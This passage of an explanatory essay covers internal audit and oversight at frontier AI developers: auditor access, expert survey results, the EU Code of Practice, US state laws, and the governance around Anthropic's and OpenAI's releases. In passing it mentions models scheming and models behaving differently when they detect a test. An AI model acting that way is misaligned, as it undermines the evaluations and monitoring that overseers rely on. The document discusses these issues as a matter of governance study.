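One recommendation is to give auditors different levels of access. General auditors would see policies and other governance documents, while technical auditors could examine model weights and logs in a "clean room", a closed computer system from which they cannot copy anything. A company can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they make. OpenAI did this when it let the organisation Apollo Research read two models' hidden reasoning to look for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

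If the company still withholds evidence, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance. Operational information is especially important because written procedures can be misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX program, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

### What the company has to provide

Schuett borrowed his six conditions for a good audit, such as a proper method and management support, from Merhout and Havelka's *Information Technology Auditing* (2008). Merhout and Havelka asked five focus groups at a large health care company and a regional bank what affects the quality of an IT audit. The groups named 108 factors, and all five rated these six as critical.

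The evidence is fairly weak. The study had only 27 participants, all with a background in auditing, so it shows what auditors think helps them. It did not measure whether audits with these advantages found more problems. Merhout and Havelka's classification of the conditions is still useful. They classify three of the six as depending on the organisation under audit, so a developer could hire excellent auditors and still get poor audits.

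Management support may be the hardest of the six to secure. Schuett notes that AI developers have historically wanted to move fast and have disliked formal processes. He was also unsure whether investors and business partners expected them to have internal auditors. A board can approve a budget and insist on access, but it cannot make busy researchers answer questions promptly and frankly. Schuett expects some distrust at first, partly because product and safety teams at some developers are already divided. Rapid growth could make trust harder to build, because auditors would constantly be dealing with new people and procedures. Gomez and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025.

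Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they also need an accepted standard for deciding whether those tests were good enough, and none exists. Schuett explains that such a standard is hard to write because the best safety practices are unsettled. The example checks that Gomez and colleagues list are a useful start, but auditors would still have to decide what counts as a pass. The first audits at AI developers will therefore be more reliable on whether a company follows its safety framework than on whether the framework is adequate.

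## Who has taken up the idea?

In the spring of 2023, when Schuett published his preprint, he and his colleagues at GovAI also surveyed experts on what AI companies should do to reduce risk. They invited 92 experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements, and 51 (55.4%) responded (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*).

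One statement was that labs "should have an internal audit team" to assess how effective their risk management is, and that this team "must be organizationally independent from senior management" and report directly to the board. Respondents were therefore judging internal audit in Schuett's narrow sense. Of the 51 respondents, 44 (86.3%) agreed, 26 of them strongly and 18 somewhat. Four were neutral, three disagreed, and nobody chose "I don't know".

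This result was typical of the survey, in which statements averaged 85.2% agreement. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), internal audit scored 1.29 and ranked 36th of the 50 statements. Pre-release risk assessments scored highest, at 1.90, and outside audits of models scored 1.80. A board risk committee and a chief risk officer scored slightly higher than internal audit, at 1.39 and 1.38, though fewer people answered those two questions because they were optional.

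Lab respondents gave internal audit an average of 1.12, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.73 among academics. These differences were not statistically significant, and the survey had only 25 respondents from labs and about a dozen from each of the other groups. But lab respondents were the most favourable of the three groups across the 50 statements as a whole, so their lower score for internal audit, which would examine the companies they work for, is at least suggestive.

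The survey shows that the idea met little opposition among AI governance specialists, but it is weak evidence that internal audit would work. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and that people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety could have added to the sample. They did not ask respondents for their reasons, and they suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. Respondents also did not have to say how much delay or expense they would accept for an audit team.

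Schuett and colleagues also held a workshop where participants discussed why good practices might not spread. One suggestion was that a lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same. In 2024, Schuett opposed relying on voluntary adoption and noted that the EU's forthcoming Code of Practice might include internal audit.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code includes internal audit, though in a weak form. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only models that pose "systemic risk", which are broadly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

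Measure 8.1 of the chapter divides the work of managing these risks into four responsibilities, which closely match those of the board and the three lines.

| Responsibility | Who would hold it | Place in the Three Lines Model | Lighter rule for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | Board | One board member can take the main responsibility |
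| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers under them | First line | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Second line | At least one executive, with no explicit ban on also running research or products |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or relevant sub-committee, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent" | Third line, with external auditors | The board periodically assesses risk management itself |

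As in Schuett's proposal, assurance goes to the board or another independent body, not the executives. But the Measure does not require any company to have an internal audit function. Under its general rule, companies assign responsibilities to internal assurance providers "if available". The arrangements in the table are a safe harbour, so a company that adopts them, as appropriate to its risks, can presume that it complies. Other companies can try to comply in a different way.

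Even the safe harbour gives developers a lot of latitude. Suppose a developer's safety team checks its own tests and sends a memo to a board committee every quarter. Schuett would not call this internal audit, because the team would be judging its own work and would still answer to an executive. But the company could argue that this arrangement was "equivalent", a word the Measure does not explain. The Measure bars the second-line executive from running research or product development, but it has no similarly explicit rule requiring the people who provide assurance to be independent of management.

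The company would also need external assurance only "as appropriate". The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for managing the risk, so the Commission could argue that a company with very dangerous models needs outside auditors, or a better internal team than the one in this example. How much the Measure requires will depend on whether the Commission makes such arguments.

The rule for smaller firms is much weaker, although a company with few employees can still build a dangerous model. A smaller firm's board can provide the assurance itself, for example by approving the company's own assessment of its safety framework. That brings back the dependence on executives that Schuett wanted internal audit to end.

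Measures 8.2 and 8.3 would help an internal audit team where one exists. Measure 8.2 requires the company's leadership to make sure that everyone with one of the four responsibilities has enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff using internal reporting channels and the company acting on what they report. It also covers protection from retaliation for people who take concerns to the authorities, but it does not make internal auditors the contact for whistleblowers.

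OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Measure 8.1. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it enforces the Act, not the Code, so a company would not commit an offence merely by lacking an internal audit function.

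Signatories have to describe in their safety frameworks how they divide responsibility for risk, and the EU's AI Office can ask them for records of their risk management. They have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore know who provides assurance at a company when the public does not.

### State laws in the United States

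California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices they use to ensure they follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law requires an internal audit function.

SB 53 provides part of what Schuett wanted for whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must pass these reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. The law would give the engineer in Schuett's example, whose research lead threatens to fire them, a route to the board. But the company can choose an investigator who is not independent of management.

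Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in response to SB 53. It describes how the company tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, protects model weights, and responds to safety incidents. An internal auditor could turn these descriptions into a checklist.

### Finance auditors and AI risk auditors

Schuett saw no internal audit function at frontier AI developers in 2024, but Anthropic now has a team with "internal audit" in its name. Anthropic's job notice *Head of IT SOX* advertises a post in its "Internal Audit SOX team", under a Head of Internal Audit. SOX is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Section 404 requires public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting.

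The new hire would test the controls on the computer systems behind the company's accounts. They would also deal with the external auditors and report to the company's leadership, board and audit committee on compliance. Another notice, Anthropic's *Head of Business Controls*, advertises a similar post for financial processes. The IT post's duties do not include checking dangerous-capability tests, compliance with the safety framework or decisions to release a model.

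The IT post also mixes the second and third lines. Whoever holds it would design and set up some of the controls, test them, and manage any repairs. Because the IIA objects to auditors checking their own recent work, someone else would have to give the board an independent opinion on those controls.

A finance team could still be a useful start. Its staff know how to check who can access a system, who approved a software change and whether the records are complete. In the earlier example, where a developer trained its model further after the safety tests, a routine check of changes to the model could have revealed the problem. To cover AI risk properly, the team would need the board to widen its mandate and hire people who understand how the models work.

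The notice also lists a salary of $300,000 to $360,000 a year. At the top of that range, the starting team of three in Schuett's blueprint would cost about $1.1 million a year in salaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. The largest developers can clearly afford such a team, though finding the right people may be difficult.

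Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already seemed to have corporate audit teams in 2023. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which filed a prospectus in June 2026, so the US rules on financial controls will affect xAI too. A corporate audit team may never examine a frontier model, though, and outsiders can't tell whether it does without seeing its charter or audit plan, which companies seldom publish. Most developers' published safety frameworks don't describe a role for internal audit.

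### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing was a test of whether going public would bring the kind of oversight Schuett wants. Anthropic had a legal reason to build up its financial controls, but Nasdaq's rules do not require internal audit and gave the company no reason to create a team for AI risk.

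The filing describes Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, because its founders control more than half of the votes on general matters. Nasdaq excuses such companies from some requirements, including having a majority of independent directors, but they still need an audit committee of independent directors.

This committee matters because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a director. The board is unusual in that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders control the other three seats with 50.1% of the votes. To be truly independent, an auditor would have to report to a committee with no executives on it, rather than to the full board.

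Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that Anthropic also has a board committee for safety and risk, which helps oversee the security and safety of its models. This committee could receive audits of AI risk while the audit committee received financial audits. The head of internal audit would then need a clear right to meet both committees without management present.

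The trust may also need independent advice. Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic's filing describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Even if Mowshowitz underrates them, part-time trustees cannot check for themselves whether staff ran a test properly.

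### Who can stop a release?

Commentators on the listing wrote more about who can delay a dangerous model than about who checks the evidence. Sharma reports that, under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

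Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say on a release. He interviewed Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, who had seen no explicit rule that the decision should go to the board. This is compatible with Sharma's account, because the framework leaves most decisions to executives.

Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds. An internal auditor would be well placed to do this. If executives judge whether a risk report relies "heavily" on the comparison with other companies, they can decide when the board and the trust get a vote. An auditor could read the report, compare it with earlier ones and tell the directors if they should have had a vote. Sharma also wants companies to record their reasons for overriding a pause before they release the model, and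 auditors could check those records.

Anthropic's framework has become harder to audit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It drops the commitment in earlier versions to reduce the risk from Anthropic's models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. The policy also sets public goals for safety work, which it calls "not hard commitments", and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress.

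An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company kept a firm promise. With a goal, the auditor has to judge whether the company made a serious effort and graded itself honestly, which takes more skill and gives executives more room to disagree.

Anthropic relies partly on outsiders for this kind of scrutiny. It aims to have independent parties review its risk reports, and for its most capable models it plans a review by at least one outside expert with no stake in the result. It also plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Internal auditors could check these logs between outside reviews. Someone independent of the developers would also need to check that the logs were complete and that the AI searching them was reliable.

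Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's governance. He points to warnings in the company's prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it does not monitor every use of them. Claude also writes most of the company's code, so Anthropic may come to understand its own processes less well. Gadinis notes that in scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders. This supports having a team inside the company, although many of those insiders kept quiet.

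At OpenAI, the power to stop a release is clearer. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. But the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 set out this power.

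The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, although many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to disclose little. The Safety Advisory Group advises the executive who makes the decision, so it does not serve as an internal audit function. Unless the committee has its own source inside the company, it may have to rely on evidence from the people who want a release to go ahead when deciding whether to halt it.
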